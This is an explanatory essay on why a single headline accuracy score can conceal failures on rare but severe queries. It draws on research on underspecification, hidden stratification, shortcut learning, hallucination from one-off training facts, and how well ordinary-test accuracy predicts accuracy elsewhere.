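# When headline accuracy justifies trust, and when safety depends on rare queries

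## What does a headline accuracy figure measure?

Headline accuracy is the single average score that a developer reports for an AI system on a test set meant to represent the system's main task. A team that has built a program to read X-rays, for example, will usually collect hundreds or thousands of X-rays, mark the program's output on each one right or wrong, and publish the share it got right. Buyers, regulators and other researchers use that figure when they decide whether to trust the system. This is reasonable for common requests, but it is much less clear how useful the figure is for requests that rarely appear in the test. People who disagree about this often use the same words to mean different things.

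A *query* is an input to the system. A *test set* is a collection of queries with checkable answers that developers keep separate from the training data. The *query distribution* is how often each kind of query occurs, either in a test set or in real use, and the two can differ a lot. A *tail query* is so rare in the test distribution that its result hardly moves the headline accuracy. *Severity* is how much harm one failure does, regardless of how often failures occur. *Validation* means gathering evidence that a system performs well enough for a stated use, and the *validation scope* is the set of uses, inputs and conditions that this evidence covers. The nearest legal term to validation scope is "intended purpose". The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines this as the use a provider has in mind, including the context and conditions specified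 in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A provider can state a purpose much wider than anything it tested.

Even the plain average is slightly ambiguous. In a February 2026 announcement, *New Report*, the US standards agency NIST points out that "the proportion of correct outputs" can mean a system's accuracy on a fixed list of test items (benchmark accuracy) or the accuracy it would have on the larger population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test items are only a sample of that population. Neither figure measures accuracy on any particular kind of query.

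A type of question can make up so little of a real test set that it barely affects the accuracy figure. In *Bridging the Gap Between Consumers’ Medication Questions and Trusted Answers*, Ben Abacha, Mrabet and colleagues at the US National Library of Medicine took 674 questions that members of the public had sent to the library's health website and sorted them into 25 types. Thirty-eight ask what a pill looks like. Ten concern overdose, including one about a child who ate a Tylenol tablet. A system that got all ten wrong and everything else right would score 98.5%. The team hand-picked questions that were understandable and answerable, so the share about overdoses in this test set is not an estimate of how often people ask about them.

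Crisis questions are also rare in larger collections. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks for health AI (test sets that many developers share). They found 73 questions involving suicidal thoughts and 36 involving self-harm, while 72.7% of all the questions were low-risk. Failing all of the crisis questions would lower a system's accuracy by at most about 0.6 percentage points.

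### Accuracy and expected harm

Suppose that queries fall into types. Write $f_i$ for the share of queries that belong to type $i$, $a_i$ for the system's accuracy on that type, and $s_i$ for the average severity of a failure there. Then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \sum_i f_i \, a_i$$

$$\text{expected harm per query} = \sum_i f_i \,(1 - a_i)\, s_i$$

The only new term in the harm formula is $s_i$. If every failure had the same severity $s$, expected harm would be $s$ times one minus the accuracy, and the most accurate system would also be the least harmful. When severities differ, a type of query can have an $f_i$ so small that it barely affects the accuracy sum and an $s_i$ so large that it accounts for most of the harm sum. The AI Act likewise defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Adding harms this way assumes that a wrong pill colour and a poisoned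 child can be measured on one scale. Some people will resist that assumption, but anyone deciding whether to ship or withhold a product makes some such comparison anyway.

A hypothetical drug-information assistant gets a million questions a month. Of these, 99.9% are routine (when to take a tablet, what a drug is for) and 0.1%, or 1,000 questions, are about overdose. The assistant answers 99% of both kinds correctly, so its headline accuracy is 99.0%. If its accuracy on overdose questions fell to zero, the number of these urgent questions it answered wrongly would rise from 10 to 1,000 a month, but its headline accuracy would fall only to 98.9%. On a test of 10,000 randomly drawn questions, chance alone typically moves a 99% score by about a tenth of a point either way, so the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance.

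Comparing systems requires a number for severity. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark for medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. The table uses the lowest and highest of these weights, 1 for a routine failure and 24 for an overdose failure, and adds another assistant that is slightly worse on routine questions.

| | Routine accuracy | Overdose accuracy | Headline accuracy | Wrong overdose answers a month | Harm a month |
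|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A, before the collapse | 99% | 99% | 99.0% | 10 | 10,230 |
| Assistant A, after the collapse | 99% | 0% | 98.9% | 1,000 | 33,990 |
| Assistant B | 98.5% | 99% | 98.5% | 10 | 15,225 |

After its collapse, Assistant A still beats Assistant B by 0.4 points on headline accuracy but does more than twice the harm. The multiplier of 24 is weak evidence of how much worse a severe harm is, because Wu and colleagues chose their multipliers for the stability of the system rankings around them. But the collapsed Assistant A comes out worse than Assistant B whenever an overdose failure is more than about five times as bad as a routine one, so the reversal holds for a wide range of multipliers.

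Errors in real systems can also be concentrated in the requests where they do the most harm. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 voice agents (systems that take phone calls and carry out requests) on scenarios where the words stay the same and only the sound changes the right action. In one, a caller agrees to a utility disconnection while a medical monitor beeps in the background. All four leading systems identified the beeping, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway, and none applied the hold that utility rules require. Across all 28 systems, the agents carried out the routine request on 41% of the calls where the sound called for protection, and over-reacted on 12% of the calls where the sound was normal. Mangla built the scenarios to contain such moments, so the results show which kind of error is more common but not how often callers encounter the problem.

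Some evidence also suggests that models with equal accuracy can differ in how severe their errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) graded the errors of 21 freely downloadable language models on a nine-level scale from harmless slip to outright fabrication. Two models had the same error rate, 0.586, but their errors became rarer at clearly different speeds as severity rose. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the ranking of models by that speed changed a great deal when Wang merged some of the severity levels.

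Most safety tests do not record the severity of failures. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates. Thirty-six distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Grading severity is difficult because it takes experts, and experts disagree, but the effort seems worthwhile. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) compares two one-word mistakes in air traffic control, where pilots and controllers exchange short formulaic instructions. Sending a pilot to "Singapore tower" instead of "Singapore ground" scores 0.39 on the study's stricter consequence-aware measure, while hearing flight level 250 instead of 240 scores 0.02. On 200 outputs, this measure correlated with controllers' ratings of acceptability at 0.68, compared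 with 0.44 for a conventional score that counts matching items.

Failure also needs to be defined carefully. In Wu and colleagues' medical cases, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a critical test. A marker who looks only for false sentences will pass an answer that contains none, even if it leaves out something critical.

A headline figure weights each category by its frequency $f_i$ in the test set, but harm depends on its frequency in real use. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a system's failure rate on each category by that category's frequency in real conversations. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. These rates are similar, but multiplying the corresponding failure rates by how often each category appears in a large collection of real chats gives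 estimates of roughly 1 and 7 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries, respectively.

Splitting the test set by some feature and scoring each part separately partly undoes the averaging. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a stratified evaluation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. It would expose Assistant A if someone had thought to make "overdose" a category and had collected enough overdose questions to fill it.

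### What a rare query is not

In the drug example the failure sits in a rare *query*. Three other situations get confused with it, and they call for different evidence.

A system can also give a rare output to a common query. Language models usually pick each answer partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer thousands of times and a dangerous one once. Suppose that one routine answer in 10,000 recommends ten times the right dose. That is about 100 dangerous answers a month, all to routine questions. *Tail behaviour* means both what the system does on tail queries and the rare outputs it gives to common ones. NIST describes a statistical method that separates these two sources of variation. The language models it tested averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, but their results varied in different ways that the averages don't show. Results differed more from question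 to question on word problems about simple tables, while models were less consistent when given the same question again on the task of judging whether arguments are logically valid.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the queries tested and the queries later received. Suppose a hospital links to the assistant from its poisoning page, and overdose questions rise from 0.1% of traffic to 10%. The collapsed Assistant A now has an overall accuracy of 89.1%, even though the assistant itself hasn't changed, because $f_i$ has risen for the questions on which it scores zero. A rare query can also do damage without any shift, arriving at the same rate as in the test set. A shift may also bring kinds of query that the test set never contained. D'Amour and colleagues describe tests for shift that draw examples from a deliberately different distribution and check whether average performance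 holds up.

Finally, an adversary may choose a query because the system fails on it, which makes past frequency a poor guide to future frequency. A phrasing that gets the assistant to name a lethal dose may never appear in a year of ordinary traffic, then arrive a thousand times the day after someone posts it online. This is one reason NIST's evaluation programme ARIA has separate exercises. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* lists model testing to check whether a system performs as advertised, red-teaming to probe adversarial or malicious use, and field testing to observe the system with human users in realistic conditions.

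### Two readings of "need not"

People say things like "a system validated on its main task need not behave sensibly on rare queries" both as a warning and as a reassurance, because "need not" is ambiguous. It can mean that the system might not behave sensibly on those queries, as in "The shop need not be open", or that it doesn't have to, as in "You need not come".

On the *no-guarantee* reading, validation on the main task gives no assurance about rare queries. D'Amour and colleagues describe ordinary validation, which uses test examples drawn at random from the same source as the training data, as a kind of contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from that source. Overdose questions may well be part of that future data, but they make up only a thousandth of it, so an assistant that fails every one of them loses only a tenth of a percentage point of overall accuracy.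 The reading is a claim about evidence, not a prediction of failure, and it is compatible with perfect overdose answers. Rajkomar and colleagues likewise say that the benchmarks provide no evidence about the neglected categories, without claiming that systems do worse there. Why a system might do worse depends on how it learns, and whether good ordinary performance suggests good rare performance is an empirical question.

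On the *no-requirement* reading, the system does not have to behave sensibly on rare queries, either because nobody relies on it for them or because too little depends on any few answers. The AI Act similarly defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. By that definition, a tool for identifying pills by colour could perform perfectly and still talk nonsense about overdoses. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so its drafters plainly considered uses outside the intended purpose too. Because the no-requirement reading is a claim about what matters, defending it requires facts about users and stakes, which test scores cannot supply.

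The medication questions include three about how to say or spell out a drug's name aloud, such as the pronunciation of Humira, and ten about overdose. A headline score guarantees equally little about either group, so whether to test one separately depends on how much its answers matter. Given the same 99.0%, someone who thinks overdose answers matter has a reason to test them separately, while someone who is sure that nobody will ever ask this assistant about an overdose does not.

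## Why can a system do its main task well and still fail on rare queries?

On the no-guarantee reading, the drug assistant can have a headline accuracy of 99% and still handle overdose questions badly. Learning to answer routine questions often improves answers to rare ones too, but it can fail to do so for at least four reasons. Training gives little weight to rare queries. Many different models can earn the same test score. A model may rely on a clue that works for most cases but not for some subgroup. And some facts appear so seldom in the training data that no training method could teach a model all of them. A single failure can have several of these causes, but it helps to distinguish them because they call for different remedies.

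### Rare errors cost little in training

Developers train most models by adjusting their parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds) to reduce a *loss*, which is higher the worse the model does on the training data. The loss is normally an average over that data. If $f_i$ is now the share of type $i$ in the training data and $\ell_i$ is the average loss on that type, then

$$\text{training loss} = \sum_i f_i \, \ell_i$$

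This has the same form as the sum for overall accuracy, and it also has no term for severity. A language model's loss on an answer is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct text. Suppose that 0.1% of the assistant's training data concerns overdoses, and that the assistant gives the correct answer a probability of 1% on those questions and 95% on routine ones. Raising the probability on overdose questions to 90% would lower the training loss by about 0.0045, which is about as much as raising the probability on routine questions to 95.4% would.

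When a model has limited capacity or training time, a tiny improvement on common queries can outweigh a huge one on rare queries. But errors on rare queries still count in training, so if the model has room to learn both, further training can keep reducing the overdose errors after most of the routine ones are gone. This mechanism therefore implies that rare types will lag behind, though not necessarily forever, and that giving them more weight will help. Some training methods do this. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, describes GroupDRO as the standard example. GroupDRO targets the worst-performing group instead of the average, but developers have to know, or be able to approximate, which group each example belongs to.

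### Many models pass the same test

Even thorough training could have produced a different model. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with about the same average error on fresh examples from the training distribution. A model $f$ has average loss $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$ on inputs $X$ with correct answers $Y$, and $\mathcal{F}^*$ is the set of models whose $R(f)$ is close to the lowest achievable. A large $\mathcal{F}^*$ is a problem only when its members behave differently on other inputs, because a procedure that selects only on $R(f)$ will return an arbitrary one.

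One of their examples is an epidemic. In a standard model, infected people transmit a disease at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$ a day. This rate is 0.2 both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. Early case counts fit both pairs of values equally well, and counting the same weeks more carefully would not tell them apart. Yet at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once with the first pair and about 4.5% with the second.

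The same thing happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, with identical code and data. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the network's starting parameters. The researchers tested the copies on the ordinary test for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and on several *stress tests*, which use specially designed inputs to check a stated expectation about behaviour. They ran the same tests on 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a separate, very large image collection. The BiT copies shared that first stage and differed only in the final stage of training. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

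| | Ordinary test | Heavy pixelation | Altered contrast | Objects in unusual settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 50 copies | 75.9 (0.1) | 19.7 (2.4) | 9.1 (0.8) | 25.9 (0.2) |
| BiT, 30 copies | 86.2 (0.1) | 55.5 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies score almost the same on the ordinary test. On heavily pixelated photos, a copy one standard deviation above the mean gets 22.1% right, and a copy one below gets 17.3%. Ordinary test scores are little help in predicting which copies will do better on corrupted photos, since the correlations are weak and their confidence intervals all include zero.

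Pixelated photos are a distribution shift, though, not rare queries within the ordinary test. Still, models with such similar scores could easily differ widely on a rare type of query. Assistant A's failures on overdose questions lowered its overall score by only a tenth of a point, about the same as the spread between the ResNet-50 copies on their ordinary test. Direct evidence from within an ordinary test set is more limited. D'Amour and colleagues also made ten versions of a skin-condition classifier and compared their accuracy by skin type. On one type, which made up a fifth of the images, accuracy varied between versions somewhat more than chance would readily explain. Another type had only 109 images, too few to support a conclusion.

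A more recent result links underspecification to rarity. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared copies of small language models. The copies came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 50 training runs assembled to study the effect of the seed. During training, the copies' predictions became similar for frequent words, but for infrequent words they ended up further apart than before training began. The loss on infrequent words fell almost throughout, so the copies were all getting better at predicting them, but in different ways. The largest of these models has 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

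When training leaves a system's answers to rare queries underspecified, retraining it with a new random seed may change those answers without changing its headline accuracy. If every retrained copy makes the same mistake, something in the data is probably causing it.

### Shortcuts and hidden subgroups

A common cause is a *shortcut*, a clue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes it right. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions.

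The chest drain is a well-studied example. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects 14 conditions in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. One is pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and can make the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain, which shows up on the X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and found that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled by hand which test cases had drains and computed the AUC for each group. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). It was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

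About 80% of the positive test cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. A tool for detecting pneumothorax is most useful for untreated patients, because the condition can kill without treatment. They would be most of the cases where the tool's answer makes a difference, even though they were a minority of the test set.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem *hidden stratification*. A label such as "pneumothorax" covers several distinct, unmarked subgroups, and good results on the biggest ones can conceal poor results on the rest. This can happen even when a model doesn't rely on a shortcut. Another model caught 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. The subtle fractures were 6% of the cases and about a third of the misses, though that is only four of twelve missed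 fractures.

Later work mostly confirms the chest-drain result. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight large pretrained image models on a different pneumothorax dataset and found that the models also used chest tubes as a shortcut. In their balanced set of 4,758 images, 74% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax showed a tube, compared with 11% of those without, so answering "pneumothorax" whenever there was a tube would be right 81% of the time.

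The effect is sometimes weaker. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) examined MedCLIP, a medical image model, on the same public collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used. MedCLIP's average confidence was clearly higher for true pneumothorax cases (0.35 to 0.41, with or without a drain) than for negative cases (below 0.25). Among the negative cases, confidence was higher when there was a drain, which is some sign of the shortcut, but it was still lower on average than for true cases.

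An ordinary test set cannot expose a shortcut that runs through all of the data. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* reports an audit of a pooled collection of eye images in seven classes. The diabetic retinopathy images came from a source that stored them 1,024 pixels wide, while the other six classes came from sources that used 512. Width alone correctly sorted 11,221 of the 11,223 images into diabetic retinopathy or not. This does not prove that any network used width as a clue, but a test set drawn at random from the same pool would contain the same clue.

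Splitting results by age, sex or hospital helps only when the relevant feature is recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clinical logs leave out many characteristics of the image signal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried grouping images automatically by the model's internal representation of them. This worked fairly well on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the cases in a high-error group and 84% in a low-error group. It did not usefully separate a set of limb X-rays.

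If a shortcut causes the failures, they should depend on whether the clue is present, and retrained copies should tend to share them. In practice, however, shortcuts and underspecification are hard to separate. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an older language model, to judge how similar two sentences are, changing only the seeds. The versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between the gender they associated with each profession and the real share of women in it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The seed therefore partly determined how heavily each version relied on the stereotype.

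### Facts that appear only once

In the cases so far, better use of the data or a better choice of model might have avoided the failure. Sometimes, though, the data doesn't contain the necessary information. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study *hallucinations* (plausible false statements) in *base models*, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have had no further training. They prove that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

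The idea builds on an estimator due to Alan Turing. Suppose a sample contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four give Einstein's, four give Marie Curie's, and two give the birthdays of people mentioned only once. Those last two statements' share of the sample, two in ten, is an estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new. A base model that imitates the source will state birthdays for new people about as often as the source does, but it has no information about the dates, so nearly all of them will be wrong. The model may well have memorised the two birthdays that appear once, but they matter here because they indicate how much the sample has missed.

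Let $s$ be the share of one-offs among $N$ training examples, and let $E$ be the number of wrong answers available for each question (the smallest such number, if it varies). With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies. It is zero for a perfectly *calibrated* model, and Kalai and colleagues show that the usual training loss pushes it towards zero. For birthdays, $E$ is 364. If 20% of 100 million training examples are one-offs and $\delta$ is zero, the error rate is at least 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 18%. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 7.7%, and with ten thousand the formula gives a negative number and so says nothing.

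The proof assumes that the training data is free of errors, each fact can be written in only one way, and questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. But the proof also assumes that the correct answers are random and independent of one another. This matters a great deal for tail queries, because knowing how a thousand drugs work may well help with another drug, while knowing a thousand birthdays does not help with the next one. A query can also be rare in the test set but common in the training data. Few people may ask the assistant about a Tylenol overdose, for example, though medical textbooks discuss it at length.

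The theorem extends an earlier one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions or the answer "I don't know". Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They trained very simple language models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of one-offs rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This fits the theorem, since miscalibration can account for the gap between the two shares.

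They also fine-tuned four older neural language models on invented biographies, and again found fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once. In one model, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40% with no loss of accuracy. In two GPT-2 models, repetition at the end made things worse, and repetition at the start cut false statements by only 8–10%. Giving some training examples more weight clearly changes a model's behaviour, but it does not reliably reduce false statements.

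Later training can teach a model to say that it does not know, so hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. One obstacle is that headline accuracy normally counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer 4,326 factual questions twice each and decline whenever it judged its two answers inconsistent. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while wrong answers fell from about 28% to about 9%. A developer choosing by headline accuracy would therefore pick the version that gave about three times as many wrong answers.

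### A recent case: questions with information missing

A model can be bad at recognising when it should decline to judge. *BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) tested six freely downloadable language models on 298 scenarios, each proposing an operation on a development board, a small circuit board that engineers use for prototypes. The model had to answer that the operation was safe, that it was unsafe, or that there was not enough information. The last answer was correct in 41 scenarios, because the description left out a quantity needed to apply the manufacturer's limit.

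The best model, Gemma-3-12B, got 69.1% of the scenarios right when it was given the manufacturer's rules and told to reason in steps. Always answering "unsafe" would have scored 48.3%. Gemma-3-12B got 8 of the 41 scenarios with missing information right (19.5%), compared with 77% of the others. No other model got more than 6 of the 41. Under these conditions, the six models answered "not enough information" in 0.3% to 4.0% of all scenarios, although it was the right answer in 13.8%. Of the 27 scenarios that all six models got wrong, 26 had missing information.

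Yang and colleagues call these scenarios "underspecified", meaning that the question lacks information. D'Amour and colleagues use the word in an unrelated sense, to describe training procedures. Six models from three families made the same mistake, which suggests a shared cause rather than an effect of the random seed used in training. The incentive to guess is a plausible explanation, but the study did not test for causes.

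Something similar happens in programming. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave models coding tasks with missing details and sampled up to 25 solutions to each. On a large fraction of the tasks, all the solutions followed the same interpretation, so comparing them would not have alerted a user to the ambiguity.

*BoardSafety* is good evidence that an overall score can hide a very weak category, but the queries in that category are not quite rare. The 41 scenarios are a sizeable share of the test, and getting all of them wrong would have lowered Gemma's score by 2.7 points, a drop someone might notice. The models tested are also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and well behind the best current ones.

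### What more data or larger models would fix

Low weight in training seems the most likely of the four problems to shrink with scale. A larger model has more room for rare material, and a larger dataset with the same proportions contains more rare examples. In Fehlauer and colleagues' experiments, copies of the larger models became more similar again late in training, while copies of the smallest ones never did.

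Underspecification shrinks less predictably than error does. BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test in the table, and its copies differed less on pixelated photos. But on photos with altered contrast, the standard deviation between copies was 1.9 points for BiT and 0.8 for ResNet-50. Data helps if it distinguishes between the candidate models, and a million more ordinary photos might not do that.

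More data from the same source may not reduce a system's reliance on shortcuts. Doubling the number of eye images would leave width just as good a clue as before, and a larger network could use it at least as well. A much smaller set of images from elsewhere, in which width doesn't correlate with the correct answer, would probably help more.

The theorem about one-off facts applies to any training algorithm, so it also holds for larger base models. More data helps if it repeats the facts that people ask about, but a bigger web crawl also adds new one-off facts, such as dates in obituaries that appear nowhere else. Letting the model look things up, or teaching it to decline to answer, deals with the problem more directly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says that some questions will remain unanswerable whatever the size of the model, but that a model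 can abstain when it is uncertain.

### Possible is not the same as likely

These mechanisms explain how a system can perform well on average and still answer rare queries badly, but not how often this happens. Rarity also doesn't reliably predict poor performance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a model that sorts limb X-rays into normal and abnormal. Metal hardware accounted for only 11% of the abnormal cases, but the model's AUC on them was 0.98, better than its overall 0.91. Degenerative joint disease accounted for 43%, and the model's AUC on those cases was only 0.76. Hardware is easy to see, while joint disease is subtle and the training labels often missed it. These differences apparently mattered more than frequency.

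Overdose questions could be like the metal hardware. If the assistant has learned from textbooks which drugs damage the liver and at what dose, it may answer overdose questions as well as routine ones. There is also evidence that systems which do better on ordinary inputs often do better on unusual ones.

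## Does performance on ordinary queries predict performance on rare ones?

Most of that evidence comes from image classifiers. Researchers have compared large numbers of models on an ordinary test and a different one, and models that do better on the first usually do better on the second. If this also held for rare queries, a buyer could learn something about the drug assistant's overdose answers from its headline accuracy. It probably holds fairly often, but there are well-documented exceptions. Even a perfect correlation across models would put no useful limit on how badly one model can fail.

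### The case for trusting the headline figure

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the ImageNet test set. They took new photos from Flickr, the same source as the originals, uploaded at around the same time, and had paid online workers check the labels under the original instructions. They then ran existing classifiers on 10,000 of the new photos. Every model did worse, by about 11 to 14 percentage points. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the results well (in per cent):

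$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

A network called ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original photos, so the line predicts 66.7% on the new ones, close to its actual score of 67.0%. The line's slope also means that better models tended to lose slightly less accuracy on the new photos. Developers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the original photos, and if this had only fitted the models to those particular photos, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues think the new photos were a little harder, since they could recover almost exactly the original scores by using only the easiest new photos.

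Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how general this is. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and varied their size, training time and amount of data. They then scored each model on images from the same source as its training data and on images from a different source. The points fell closest to a line when the team rescaled accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. This stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for about eleven times as much as going from 50% to 51%. The fitted relation is

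$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx m \, \Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy}) + c$$

where $m$ and $c$ are constants for each pair of test sets. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

| Change between the two tests | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos, rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Small everyday photos, with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
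| Satellite images, later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is the most encouraging one for rare queries. The new score is a model's accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst, and ordinary accuracy predicted that score very well. However, a whole region is a much bigger category than overdose questions.

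Miller and colleagues also prove that a line should appear in a simplified setting. Two classes of examples form round clouds of points in a space with $d$ dimensions, and the change between tests moves the clouds in a random direction. When $d$ is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction any given classifier relies on, so the change affects all the classifiers by nearly the same rule. Departures from the line shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The proof requires the direction to be independent of the models, and the line can break down if an adversary chooses the direction after seeing the models. The change also isn't random when a shortcut stops working, because it removes the clue that the models use.

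Both studies tested image classifiers that newer systems have long surpassed, so their slopes and accuracy drops are not estimates for a current language model. They still show that accuracy on ordinary inputs can be very informative about performance elsewhere.

### Where the relation breaks down or reverses

Miller and colleagues themselves found an exception in Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images from several hospitals. The task is to detect whether an image contains tumour, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models that scored 95% on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. This looks like underspecification, where a buyer can predict almost nothing about a model's accuracy at a new hospital from its accuracy at familiar ones.

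Higher accuracy on ordinary data sometimes goes with lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, many times and for different lengths of time. For nearly every network, the versions that did slightly better on familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. Because these versions differed little in their accuracy on familiar hospitals, the team also trained versions that had to rely on different features from one another. Their accuracy covered a wider range, which made the pattern clearer. Accuracy on familiar hospitals and the new one rose together up to a point, after which gains on familiar hospitals came with losses on the new one. The team found reversals of varying strength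 on four of five other datasets.

Teney and colleagues prove, for a simple linear model, that adding a feature that helps on familiar data but misleads on new data can lower the error on familiar data and raise it on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data negative.

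Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed the reversal because of how they chose models. When they kept only the versions trained for one fixed length of time and pooled all ten networks, the reversal disappeared from their own results. Researchers also commonly discard every version except the one with the best ordinary accuracy, which removes the versions that would have revealed a trade-off. A developer who picks the final version of a product by headline accuracy does the same thing. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often reversals occur, so their results justify checking for one but don't show that one is likely.

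Even in a test where performance on ordinary and rare queries is positively related overall, an assistant that does better on ordinary queries can do worse on rare ones. For example, the collapsed Assistant A had higher headline accuracy than Assistant B but got every overdose question wrong.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for real cases of this. Its method, OODSelect, searches the new data for groups of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. It found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some made up more than half of the new test set. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an account from the researchers' own department, MIT EECS, reports that chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients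 with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity, and that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another.

The method looks for reversals, and in a large enough dataset, chance alone would produce a few examples that better models get wrong. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the groups are large and their members have something recognisable in common. The researchers also separated out examples that were hard to classify. Still, the results don't show how likely any particular rare category is to be one of these groups.

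Shortcuts seem to matter more here than subgroup membership alone. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting a model's performance on new data. The methods failed on datasets whose subgroups involved a strong misleading correlation. When the subgroups were ordinary image categories, five of the methods ranked performance reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 (1 would be a perfect ranking). Good ordinary performance is therefore better evidence about a rare category when no shortcut separates it from the common ones, but a developer often doesn't know whether one does.

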